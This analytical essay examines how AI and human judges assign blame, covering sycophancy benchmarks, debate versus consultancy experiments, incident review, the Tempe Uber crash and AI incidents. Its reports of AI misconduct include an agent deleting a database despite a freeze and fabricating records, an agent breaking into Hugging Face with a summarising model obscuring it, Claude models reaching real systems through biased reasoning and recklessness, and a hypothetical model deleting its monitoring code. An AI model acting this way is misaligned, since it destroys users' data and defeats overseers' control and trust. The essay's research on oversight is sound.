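A judge often hears only one party's account of a dispute, and a model may favour that party. Researchers call a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user sycophancy. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, tested eight models on posts from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole, whose users judge posters' accounts of their own conflicts. On average, the models cleared 42 per cent of the posters the forum had condemned.

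That doesn't prove that the models were favouring the poster, since a model might just have different moral standards from Reddit's. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the same work, deals with this by telling each conflict from both sides. The researchers took 1,591 posts in which the forum had cleared the poster, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. A judge then said only whether each narrator was in the wrong. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge cleared both narrators. Whatever the judge's moral standards, they should normally favour only one side of the same conflict. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) therefore treats finding neither narrator in the wrong as the clearest sign that a model is giving in to its user.

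On average, the 11 models cleared both narrators in 48 per cent of pairs. The rate was 15 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22 per cent for GPT-5, 40 per cent for GPT-4o and 68 per cent for Llama-3-8B. A company that used Llama-3-8B to settle conflicts like these could expect about two thirds of the verdicts to depend on who complained.

A judge might clear both people for reasons other than favouring the narrator. It might find that neither did anything wrong, but the two permitted answers don't let it say so about the whole conflict. A judge that almost never finds fault with anyone would also score badly, even if it didn't favour narrators. The score ignores judges that condemn both narrators, which could be just as inconsistent.

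Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, checked the rewritten posts and found that 52 per cent had lost important details. Keeping only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points. At least part of the original score is therefore probably due to missing information, since a judge who never learns about the worst thing a narrator did has good reason to clear them. Most of the score seems to remain after the correction, though. Wang also found that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 cleared both narrators in 49 per cent of pairs, compared with 66 per cent for DeepSeek V3, which suggests that reasoning before the verdict may reduce sycophancy.

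### Flattering the narrator or believing the account

A judge could side with a narrator because the narrator is its user or because the narrator's account is persuasive. Retelling the post in the third person helps separate these explanations, because the narrator is then no longer the judge's user.

When Cheng and colleagues removed the user from the story, the share of pairs in which the model cleared both narrators fell from 40 to 35 per cent for GPT-4o and from 68 to 64 per cent for Llama-3-8B, and rose from 67 to 68 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B. If flattery of the user were the main cause, the change should have reduced these rates much more. The models may instead have accepted a one-sided story, or tended not to condemn the person it was about.

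More recent models also show little direct favouritism towards the user. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, used posts whose authors Reddit had condemned, and rewrote them so that the author became "Person A". They then compared each model's replies to the original and rewritten versions. A pair of replies scored 1 if the model was softer on the author in the first-person version, 0 if it was softer in the third-person version, and one half if it assigned the same fault in both. Averaging the pairs gives

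score = ½ + (a − b)/2,

where a is the share of pairs in which the first-person reply was softer and b is the share in which the third-person reply was softer. A score of 0.5 means no overall shift towards or away from the user.

GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, while Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. For Llama, the share of pairs in which the first-person reply was softer was 12 percentage points higher than the share in which the third-person reply was softer. The other three models were neutral or very slightly harsher on their users. But the score is an average, so a model that was softer on half of its users and harsher on the other half would also score 0.5.

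The comparison also depends on what counts as the same amount of fault. In one pair, which Isley and colleagues published as a deliberately difficult example, the poster had called a friend's political opinion stupid. The first-person reply said flatly that the poster was in the wrong. The third-person reply said that Person A had been slightly wrong in how they put it, and defended much of their wider position. The model that compared the replies classed them as the same because both criticised the insult. An overseer asked to give each person a percentage of the blame might well have given different figures for the two versions.

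Instructions about tone can also shift the verdict. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, meaning to show that it had considered the user's perspective, raised its score from 0.47 to 0.56. Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.54. The scores hardly moved when the models wrote a reply first and adjusted its tone afterward. A company that asks its model judge to be considerate to customers could therefore change who gets blamed.

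Tone is a poor guide to the verdict. Cheng and colleagues report that models emotionally validated both narrators in 60 per cent of pairs, but a reply can comfort two people and still hold one of them responsible. When Isley and colleagues had a model rewrite human comments to be more receptive, the verdict stayed the same in 97.9 per cent of cases, but the rewritten comments scored much higher on common measures of social sycophancy. For questions of fault, the number of conflicting verdicts is much better evidence than any warmth score.

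A model's verdict may depend more on whether it is judging a user or replying to one than on whether the story says "I" or "Person A". *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares models' independent evaluations of posts with their replies to the people who wrote them. The replies shifted towards agreement or taking no position. Two of the models switched from clearing the poster to condemning them in only 4.0 and 3.5 per cent of posts. Isley and colleagues compared one reply with another, so their test would miss any softening caused by replying itself.

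### Where the leaning comes from

Models may learn to side with their users from training on biased preference ratings. Cheng and colleagues found that the preferred responses in existing preference datasets were more validating and less direct than the rejected ones.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the stage of training at which this happens. They ran the benchmark, including the 1,591 two-sided conflicts, on three small open models at successive stages of training. They again counted a model as sycophantic on a conflict if it cleared both narrators. Their summary score for the benchmark leaves out these conflicts and covers warmth, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. In supervised fine-tuning, which comes before preference training, a model learns to imitate example answers. After that stage, the models' summary scores had already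 reached at least 95 per cent of their level after preference training.

This makes preference ratings less likely to be the main source of the problem, at least in small models. But many of the example answers came from larger models that had already been through preference training, so preference ratings could have caused the habit indirectly. The summary score also measures manner more than verdicts, so a model's willingness to clear both narrators might develop differently.

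### A bystander's explanation

A judge may also read an explanation from someone who was not involved. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, gave three models short descriptions of a person's success or failure and asked them to explain it by effort, ability, the difficulty of the task or luck. The researchers measured how far each model favoured causes within the person:

d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck).

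Each p is the probability the model assigns to that cause. If a model explaining a failed exam assigns 0.4 to low effort, 0.2 to low ability, 0.3 to a hard exam and 0.1 to bad luck, then d is 0.2, which means it attributes the failure slightly more to the person than to outside causes.

In one setting, which Raj and colleagues call "actor-observer", the description included an observer who offered one of the four explanations. The model itself had no role in the story, so this setting does not test the same thing as the Ambiguous Failure Benchmark. The observer's explanation might be useful evidence, since observers sometimes know why a person failed. But the models' answers also shifted when the prompt added the observer's identity, such as their race or religion, which is irrelevant to how someone did on an exam. The paper is inconsistent about which models reacted most, reporting in one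 place that larger models were more sensitive to identity and in another that the smallest model was the most affected when explaining successes.

All three models were more likely to attribute a person's failure to low effort or ability when the description mentioned a second person who had failed at the same task, even though two failures normally suggest that the task was hard. Similarly, mentioning other users who had lost files in an incident review might make the student look more careless, when it should raise doubts about the agent. This is speculative, because the descriptions were very short and concerned people's achievements, not AI systems.

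### How this differs from the camera effect

As in the camera experiments, these judges reached different verdicts on the same event because of something that should not have mattered. Moving a camera from the suspect to the detective changes who fills the screen, but telling a model that it was the agent doesn't change the record or make the agent more prominent. A change in the verdict is therefore better described as loyalty to a role than as an effect of prominence. Likewise, putting a patch in the model's turn instead of the user's doesn't in itself make the patch more noticeable.

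These changes are therefore neither viewpoint effects nor information effects as defined here. They are still unjustified, and equal focus wouldn't fix them. A judge could see a balanced record of the thesis case and still excuse the agent because the judge was told that it is the agent.

The narrator effect is closer to the camera effect, because changing the narrator also changes what the account dwells on. But narrators are usually the most prominent people in their own stories, and the subjects of many of the sentences. If models treated prominent people as the cause, as viewers of the filmed confessions did, they should have blamed narrators more. Instead, they often cleared both parties. A first-person account is perhaps more like body-camera footage, except that the narrator appears in the account while the officer is out of sight in the footage.

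A developer who compares different views can easily confuse these influences with prominence. Suppose one judge reads the student's complaint and another reads the agent's reasoning trace. The two records differ in who is prominent, who tells the story and which facts are included. If the judge is the same model that wrote the trace, it might also blame the agent less because it recognises its own work. Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when models rated their own output, so if the agent received less blame in that case, the developer could not assume that the trace contained a good excuse.

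## Debate: what the judge sees of each side

An overseer who reads only the student's complaint, or only the agent's reasoning trace, sees one side of the case. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner, so the judge should see both sides. The organisers assign each debater an answer, usually without asking which one it believes. The debaters take a fixed number of turns, often three each, to argue for their own answer and attack the other. They may quote from a document or log, which the judge can't always read.

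*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) includes instructions for a debate about whether a model's response contains an error. Each debater reasons in private before writing an argument, and the judge sees the argument but not the reasoning. Debaters are told to favour quotations that the system can verify and warned of penalties for repetition. Verification presumably confirms only that the quoted words appear in the source, so a debater could still leave out the sentence that follows. In a debate about an agent's conduct, the debaters' private reasoning is separate from the agent's reasoning trace, which is part of the evidence.

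Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one adviser, who argues for one answer and can usually be questioned. In most of these experiments, the adviser defends the right answer about half the time, so a judge who always agreed would also be right about half the time.

### How far the camera comparison goes

The judge hears one adviser in consultancy, a little like a camera pointed at one party, and both in debate, a little like the side view that showed the suspect and the detective equally. But the advisers aren't the parties whose fault the judge is deciding. An adviser arguing that the model was at fault will mostly talk about the model, which makes the accused party the most prominent one in that consultancy. The student's advocate could likewise spend most of a debate talking about the model.

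Debate and consultancy also differ in what the judge hears. Viewers of the filmed confessions heard the same words whichever way the camera pointed, but a judge in consultancy never hears the opponent's objections and may miss facts that only an opponent would mention. If judges do better with debate, much of the improvement could come from this extra information, so it wouldn't show that equal focus had corrected a viewpoint effect.

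### What a lone adviser does to the judge

The experiments comparing debate with consultancy measure whether judges pick the right answer, not how they assign blame. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, before and after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser (consultancy). Each format had 448 sessions. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy. Debate's advantage was large among people with mainstream views, but among sceptics it was small enough to be due to chance.

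The overall change under consultancy was small, even though judges moved strongly towards the adviser's side. Based on the session counts that Rahman and colleagues report, agreement with the adviser rose from about 62 to 84 per cent when the adviser was right, and from about 39 to 63 per cent when the adviser was wrong. A lone adviser therefore moved judges by 22 to 24 points in either case, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. In a dispute over fault, choosing which side the adviser argues would go some way towards choosing the verdict.

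Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern with claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the adviser, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. People's accuracy fell from 51.25 to 48.75 per cent with consultancy, a difference well within chance, and rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. These tests also compared each group with its own starting point, not with the other group. The debate group finished about nine points ahead, close to the ten-point gap that Rahman and colleagues found.

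Debate didn't reliably help model judges. In the same experiments, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. A developer who tests a debate format on a model judge could therefore misjudge how it will affect people.

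Hearing both sides may help most when the judge would otherwise defer to a mistaken model. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions on which GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time, and told them that it was usually right. Half read its arguments for both answers before questioning it, which gave the answers close to equal focus but included no rebuttal. This half was no more accurate overall than the other, but was more accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Recchia and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger model advisers and became less accurate as a result. Consultancy might therefore become a worse way to settle a dispute as the advisers improve.

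*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a version of consultancy in which the adviser is the party under review. A model solved a coding or logic problem, then defended its solution to a weaker model acting as judge. In the debate version, a critic said whether it agreed with the solution and why. The judge could see the problem and the solution in both versions, so the critic was not revealing a hidden document. The researchers scored judges on how well they recognised right and wrong solutions, weighting the two equally.

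Adding the critic raised that score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five model pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. In those three, judges accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often. A judge that heard only the solver's defence became more likely to accept the solution, whether it was right or wrong. If judgements of fault follow the same pattern, a judge that heard only the agent's explanation of the thesis deletion would probably be too lenient towards the agent.

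In Elasky and colleagues' coding tests, having two independent advisers each defend their own solution didn't close the gap with debate. The critic seems to have helped by giving the judge something specific to check, such as an input that made the program fail. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement rather than later rebuttals. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge often summarised what the critic had said instead of checking it. Even when both sides give the same number of speeches, the judge can therefore end up relying on claims it hasn't checked.

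### Four ways of arguing the same case

The debate experiment most relevant to blame asked people which of two suspects was guilty. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used four detective stories about minor mysteries, such as a missing diamond necklace. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each debater retold the story using facts that favoured their side, then made their accusation, then rebutted the other's. The participants read only these six speeches, not the original story.

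The researchers tested four rhetorical techniques: anchoring, jargon, fallacies and verbosity. A debater using anchoring presented one incriminating point as the starting point and returned to it in the rebuttal. A debater using jargon described ordinary facts in legal or forensic language. Fallacies included misrepresenting the opponent's claim and pretending that only two explanations were possible. A debater using verbosity added a second reason. The debater accusing the culprit used each technique in some debates, and the other debater used it in others, while the opponent's speeches stayed the same. With two versions of each technique and one unmanipulated debate per story, there were 68 debates.

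Liu and colleagues preregistered their plan and recruited 400 people through Prolific, each of whom judged one debate. They excluded two people who failed a question about the story and 29 who read faster than 400 words a minute, a limit that was not in the plan. Among the remaining 369, the techniques shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

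| Technique | Average shift (points) | 95% interval | What changed in the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | The debater kept returning to one point |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | The same facts appeared in technical language |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | The debater drew flawed conclusions from the same facts |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | The debater added a reason and the facts behind it |

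None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect on its own, and they showed no sign of differing from one another. Only 72 to 76 people saw each technique, so the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish a small effect from a large one.

Anchoring is the technique most relevant to prominence, because it uses the same evidence but keeps bringing the reader back to one point against one suspect. But the debater also tells the reader to weigh everything else against that point, which does more than draw attention to it. Verbosity gives a suspect more space too, but the extra reason it adds may be a good one, so some of its 11.1 points could come from the added information. A fairer test of length would repeat or pad the existing argument without adding anything new. Jargon and fallacies mostly affect how convincing an argument seems, so they are of little use for studying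 prominence.

The average shift probably overstates what these techniques would do in ordinary debates, because people saw only manipulations that had already worked on a model. Before the experiment, Liu and colleagues showed each manipulated debate to six model judges. They kept the debate only if at least one judge moved towards the side using the technique and none moved away.

Oddly, the techniques seem to have helped only the second speaker, compared with ordinary debates in which neither side used one. Readers chose the first speaker's suspect 70.8 per cent of the time in ordinary debates, 66.9 per cent when the first speaker used a technique, and 49.7 per cent when the second speaker did. The 8.6 points are half the gap between the last two figures. First speakers may have already won over nearly everyone they could, or the 72 people who judged the ordinary debates may have been an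 unusual group.

People were not good at noticing the techniques. About 55 per cent of those who read a manipulated debate said they had noticed some bias, compared with 49 per cent of those who read an unmanipulated one. The 30 per cent who correctly named the side using a technique chose that side less often than everyone else did (48 per cent against 63 per cent). Familiarity with the technique made no difference, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Confidence was a better guide in the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, where people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 75 per cent of the time. A developer shouldn't assume that a confident judge was unaffected by the debaters' style.

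Choosing the guilty suspect is also simpler than dividing fault, because each story had only one culprit and gave the correct solution. The thesis case has no single culprit and no solution to check the verdict against.

### Speaking first and speaking last

Liu and colleagues also report a large advantage for the first speaker. People were right 63 per cent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41 per cent when the accuser spoke second. In the unmanipulated debates, the figures were 75 and 32 per cent.

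Each story kept the same speaking order throughout, so the apparent advantage of speaking first could come partly or even wholly from differences between the stories. The culprit's accuser spoke first in the stories about a missing quarterback and the necklace, and second in the stories about a briefcase and a school trophy. Among participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72 and 66 per cent on the first two stories, and 29 and 51 per cent on the others.

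The first speakers' cases weren't obviously stronger, however. The six model judges chose the first speaker in only 9 of their 24 verdicts on the unmanipulated debates. People may therefore have been more influenced by whichever account they read first, though the models might have been biased toward the second speaker in a way that hid a difference in quality.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* that a model judge favoured the second speaker. Four models debated 145 moral and other subjective questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged them. In these sequential debates, the second speaker could read the first speaker's latest argument before replying, and also had the last word. The second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in all but one pairing of models.

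The second speaker has one more chance to answer an argument, so some of its wins may come from a good reply that the other side never got to challenge, rather than from prominence. In a simultaneous debate, both sides write each round without seeing the other's latest argument, which removes the extra reply. Researchers can also swap the order in which the judge reads the speeches. Swapping wouldn't make sense in a sequential debate, where the second speaker's text responds to the first's.

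Early impressions can matter for model judges as well. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) reports that models acting as jurors in criminal cases showed "sticky early impressions", and that a defendant's statement could help or hurt the defendant. Together, these results make it hard to predict whether going first would help or harm the student's advocate, since the effect may depend on the judge as well as the format.

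### A debate about the deleted folder

Suppose a developer uses debate to decide whether the model or the student's instruction was mainly at fault for the loss of her transcripts. The debater arguing against the model would probably start with the line in the reasoning trace where the agent notes that the folder may include source material. The debater would say that an agent that sees such a risk should ask before deleting files it can't restore, and that this agent thought about asking and decided not to.

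The opposing debater would point out that the student asked for only the final version, never mentioned transcripts, and had switched off the approval prompts an hour earlier. The drafts had not changed in five months. From the agent's position, it was reasonable to take this plain request to mean that the drafts should be deleted.

In the rebuttals, the debater blaming the model could reply that turning off routine prompts doesn't authorise the agent to ignore its own doubts, and that "final version" refers to drafts of the thesis, not to research data. The other debater might answer that "may include source material" was only a guess, and that an agent that stopped for every such guess would be useless for cleaning up folders.

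Like any forced choice, this verdict wouldn't show whether the judge gave the model 55 or 95 per cent of the fault. The debaters also have little reason to blame the software that let the deletion run without a backup, even though such software was the most commonly named cause in the incident reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed. Asking the judge to assign shares of the fault, including a share for the people who set up the system, would avoid both problems.

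Some existing systems for tracing failures allow more than one culprit. *Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac, 2025) describes a panel of model analysts that examines the record of a failed task and votes on which agent or agents caused the failure. The panel named the right agent about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 53 to 58 per cent for the best older methods. The analysts see nearby steps in full and distant ones only in compressed form, so some parts of the record are still more prominent than others. But the researchers measured who caused the error, not who deserved blame, and the records didn't present a model and its user as opposing sides.

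The developer would have at least four choices about what the judge sees in the thesis debate. No published experiment seems to have tested whether any of these choices changes how people divide blame between a model and its user.

Speaking order is the first of these choices. If the debater who blames the model goes first, the judge learns of the model's doubt before learning that the student had switched off the prompts, and that doubt may color how the judge reads everything else. If the debater who blames the student goes last, the other debater can't answer the final point. Simultaneous turns would solve that second problem, but the judge would still have to read one side first, so the developer would need to swap the order between judges.

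Equal word limits should stop one side from winning just by saying more, but they don't guarantee equal focus on the model and the student. If each debater has 300 words, the model's accuser might spend 240 of them on the model, while the opponent spends 200 on the student and 100 on the model. The model then takes up 340 of the 600 words, or about 57 per cent. If the developer also attaches the agent's 400-word trace and the student's eleven-word request, which don't count towards the limits, the model's share rises to about 73 per cent. Very tight limits may also force a debater to drop a fact that would have changed the verdict.

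Access to the reasoning trace could help either side. The accuser would quote the agent's doubt, while the opponent would quote its view that the instruction already covered the matter. If only the accuser can read the trace, the judge may see the doubt without the excuse. Giving both debaters access should let each correct a misleading quotation, but the agent will also become more prominent if both quote the trace at length. The defendant statements in the juror experiment suggest that even a quotation chosen to help the agent could count against it.

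Showing the student's messages in full would let the judge check what the debaters say about her, which could matter a great deal when they disagree about what she authorised. In earlier debate experiments that Elasky and colleagues review, debate had a greater advantage over consultancy when judges couldn't read the source text. A judge with all of the messages might therefore depend less on either debater. But the full messages would also give the student more space and perhaps reveal unrelated things about her, such as impatience with the agent earlier that day. If the judge then blamed her more, the change could be an information effect, a viewpoint effect or both.

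## Incident review: which record the reviewer starts from

Unlike a debate judge, who receives two prepared cases, an incident reviewer usually starts with whichever record arrives first, such as a video, a complaint or a reasoning trace, and has to find the rest. The reviewer also knows from the start that something went badly wrong.

The three cases below are two investigations and a lawsuit, not experiments. They concern the cause of a crash, the misbehaviour of several models and a company's legal liability, not blame itself. People reached the conclusions in all three, although other models did much of the reading in the case about models.

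### Four steps of a review

A careful reviewer preserves the records, builds a timeline, works out what each party could have known at each point, and only then assigns causes. The view shown to the reviewer can affect all four steps.

Preserving the records comes first because evidence disappears and some of the people who hold it have a stake in the result. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* points out that the AI company has the fastest access to the technical evidence and strong reasons to settle quickly on a coherent story. An agent can also spoil the evidence. According to AI Investigations, an online collection of case files, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 despite an explicit freeze on changes, wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible, and fabricated records.

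The choice of what to save also limits who can become prominent in a later review. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wants independent investigators to have, including complete transcripts, staff interviews, access to training data and the ability to run the models involved. Nearly all of this is about the model or the company that made it. In the thesis case, a reviewer would learn a great deal about the agent from this material, but the student's deadline and missing backup would probably enter the record only if somebody asked her.

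Someone has to decide where a timeline starts and how finely to divide it, so it is less neutral than it looks. A timeline that starts with the agent's delete command omits that the student switched off the approval prompts an hour earlier. A timeline built from the reasoning trace will also contain far more entries for the agent than for the student.

When records are long, models often summarise them before any person reads them. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 when it investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, even though a version of GPT-5.6 had taken part in the break-in. One of the summaries did not make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive. METR had no specific evidence that the omission was intentional, but a reviewer who read only the summary would have started from a milder version of events.

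*The Field Guide to Understanding 'Human Error'*, by the accident researcher Sidney Dekker, has a useful image for the third step. The people involved in an accident are inside a tunnel and can't see around the next bend, while the reviewer stands outside and can see both ends. Dekker wants reviewers to go into the tunnel and find out why an action made sense to the person at the time, given their goals and what they could see. This stops the reviewer from blaming people for ignoring facts they never had, but it doesn't settle who was at fault, because an action can make sense to someone and still be careless.

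Seeing events from inside one party's situation is itself a view, though, and as with body-camera footage, it can make that party look less culpable. A reviewer who reconstructs only the agent's situation may therefore end up too lenient towards the agent. The thesis case needs the same exercise for everyone involved:

| Fact | The student | The agent | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The folder held the only copy of the transcripts | Could have remembered | Had noted possible source material | Could not know |
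| There was no backup | Knew | Could have asked or checked | Could expect this of some users |
| The approval prompts were off | Had switched them off | Knew only if the software passed this on | Had provided the switch |
| The thesis was due the next morning | Knew | Knew only if she had mentioned it | Could not know |

This step is easier in one respect with a model than with a person, because the software may have logged every word the model received, while nobody logs what a person notices. But a model can receive a fact without using it, and its trace may not reliably show whether it did.

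Deciding what caused a failure is partly deciding what to fix. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring its actions. If the model was confused, perhaps while trying to make the system faster, blocking destructive actions until a user approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it would find a way around that block. A reviewer who sees only the commands may be unable to tell whether the model was confused or meant to escape, and one who sees only the model's explanation may believe it.

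### Knowing how it ended

Knowing the outcome is a separate source of bias from the view a reviewer is shown. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who learned how a historical episode had ended thought that ending had been more likely all along, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) found that people judged medical decisions to be worse when the result was bad, although the doctor had known the same things whether the result was good or bad.

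These experiments changed the outcome and kept the emphasis the same, so giving each party equal focus wouldn't remove the bias. But the outcome can change which parts of a record stand out. If the student had found a copy of the transcripts in her email, the agent's remark about source material would have been the same, but hardly anyone would have read it as an ignored warning.

How much a reviewer can learn from a loss depends on what they already know about the risk. If they have no idea how risky such deletions are, they can reasonably treat the loss as some evidence that the risk was high. If they already know that one cleanup in a thousand destroys something valuable, they learn almost nothing about the general risk from one more case.

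### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over in an emergency.

Three days later, the police released a short video from two cameras in the car. The outward view shows a dark road and the woman appearing in the headlights just before the impact. The inward view shows the operator looking down for several seconds.

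Tempe's police chief, who had watched the footage before its release, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the collision would have been hard to avoid whether a human or the software was driving, because the woman had come out of the shadows. After the release, much of the public comment was about the operator's downward glances. Arizona's governor, who called the video disturbing and alarming, instead faulted Uber for failing to put public safety first and suspended its testing in the state.

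The outward camera gave a misleading impression of the light. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, visited at night and found that the streetlights would have lit the woman's path well enough for the operator to see her (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). In a police test, an officer driving the same car could see a stand-in from 637 feet away, though the officer was going 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for.

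The inward-facing video couldn't show what the operator was looking at. Before it had the phone records, the NTSB reported her statement that she had been monitoring the driving system's interface and had not been using either of her phones. If so, looking down was part of her job, since Uber had given operators a tablet for recording unusual events. Streaming records later showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip, and tablet data showed that she had not been using the tablet just before the crash. A reviewer who blamed her more after learning this would be showing an information effect.

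Data from the car showed a failure that neither camera could capture. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Its classification of her switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and with each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When the system determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back emergency braking for one second, as designed. It then applied no emergency braking because the brakes could no longer prevent the collision, only soften it.

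The company's records extended the review further, to Uber's own decisions. In late 2017, Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car. It had also disabled the Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, to avoid interference with Uber's own system. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber could check on its operators with the inward camera, but rarely did. It had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in about the ten months before the crash, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage.

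Even so, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety management first among the contributing factors, followed by the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the state's weak oversight. An attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Once the car had left the bend, full braking within 1.9 seconds would have stopped it short of the woman. The fuller record therefore suggests that the early focus on the operator was at least partly justified.

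Readers' impressions may also depend on how much of the NTSB's report they read. The statement of probable cause begins with the operator. But of the 19 findings, 11 concern Uber's driving system, staffing or safety management, and two are mainly about the operator's inattention. The six recommendations go to regulators, the state, an association of vehicle administrators and Uber. None of this divides fault among the parties, because the NTSB doesn't assign fault or blame. Federal law also keeps its reports out of civil lawsuits for damages.

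Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, a human operator who had little control over what it did can take the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

The idea of a moral crumple zone fits the Tempe crash only partly. The operator could have taken control at any time, and she broke a rule she knew. But Uber's choices had made her the last safeguard in a job that people do badly. The NTSB calls her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The following year, prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide,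 and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. That pattern resembles a moral crumple zone, but criminal law also makes it easier to charge a person who was watching television than a company with poor safety management.

Hindsight is another possible influence. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that the events were predictable except for their exact time and place. Such a claim is easy to make once the outcome is known, but evidence from before the crash supports this one. Uber's training covered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. A company's records from before the harm are a good check on whether a reviewer is relying on hindsight.

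None of this can prove a viewpoint effect, because nobody showed comparable groups the same facts with different emphasis. The people who reacted to the video in March 2018 had none of the phone records or driving-system data, so any later change of mind could have come entirely from new information. The police chief, the public and the governor also had different responsibilities, which could explain their different reactions.

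Experiments on automated driving fill only part of the gap. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, found that people blamed the machine less than the human for a crash when the two shared control of the car and both had made an error. The study measured blame in a situation like the one in Tempe, but it varied who made the error, not the view. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers in Dilemma Situations From Different Perspectives* (2019) did vary the position from which people saw a dangerous situation. People who saw it from the pedestrian's position preferred actions that endangered the people in the car rather than themselves. But they were choosing what a car should do, not judging who was at fault for a crash, so self-interest may explain the result better than prominence does.

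### Claude models on the open internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes how Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations during tests. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Its instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had left the internet connection open, and neither firm noticed.

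In their reasoning traces, the models repeatedly stated that the systems were part of the exercise. Relying largely on these statements, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the test, and an alignment failure is model behaviour that departs from what the developers intend. On this reading, the models had made a reasonable mistake because people had told them something false.

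In September, Anthropic withdrew that reading. It wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when the main evidence was what Claude had said it believed. In the new assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident and identified two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when it could cause harm.

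The table compares the two accounts of the models that appeared in both.

| Model | July account | What the September assessment added |
|---|---|---|
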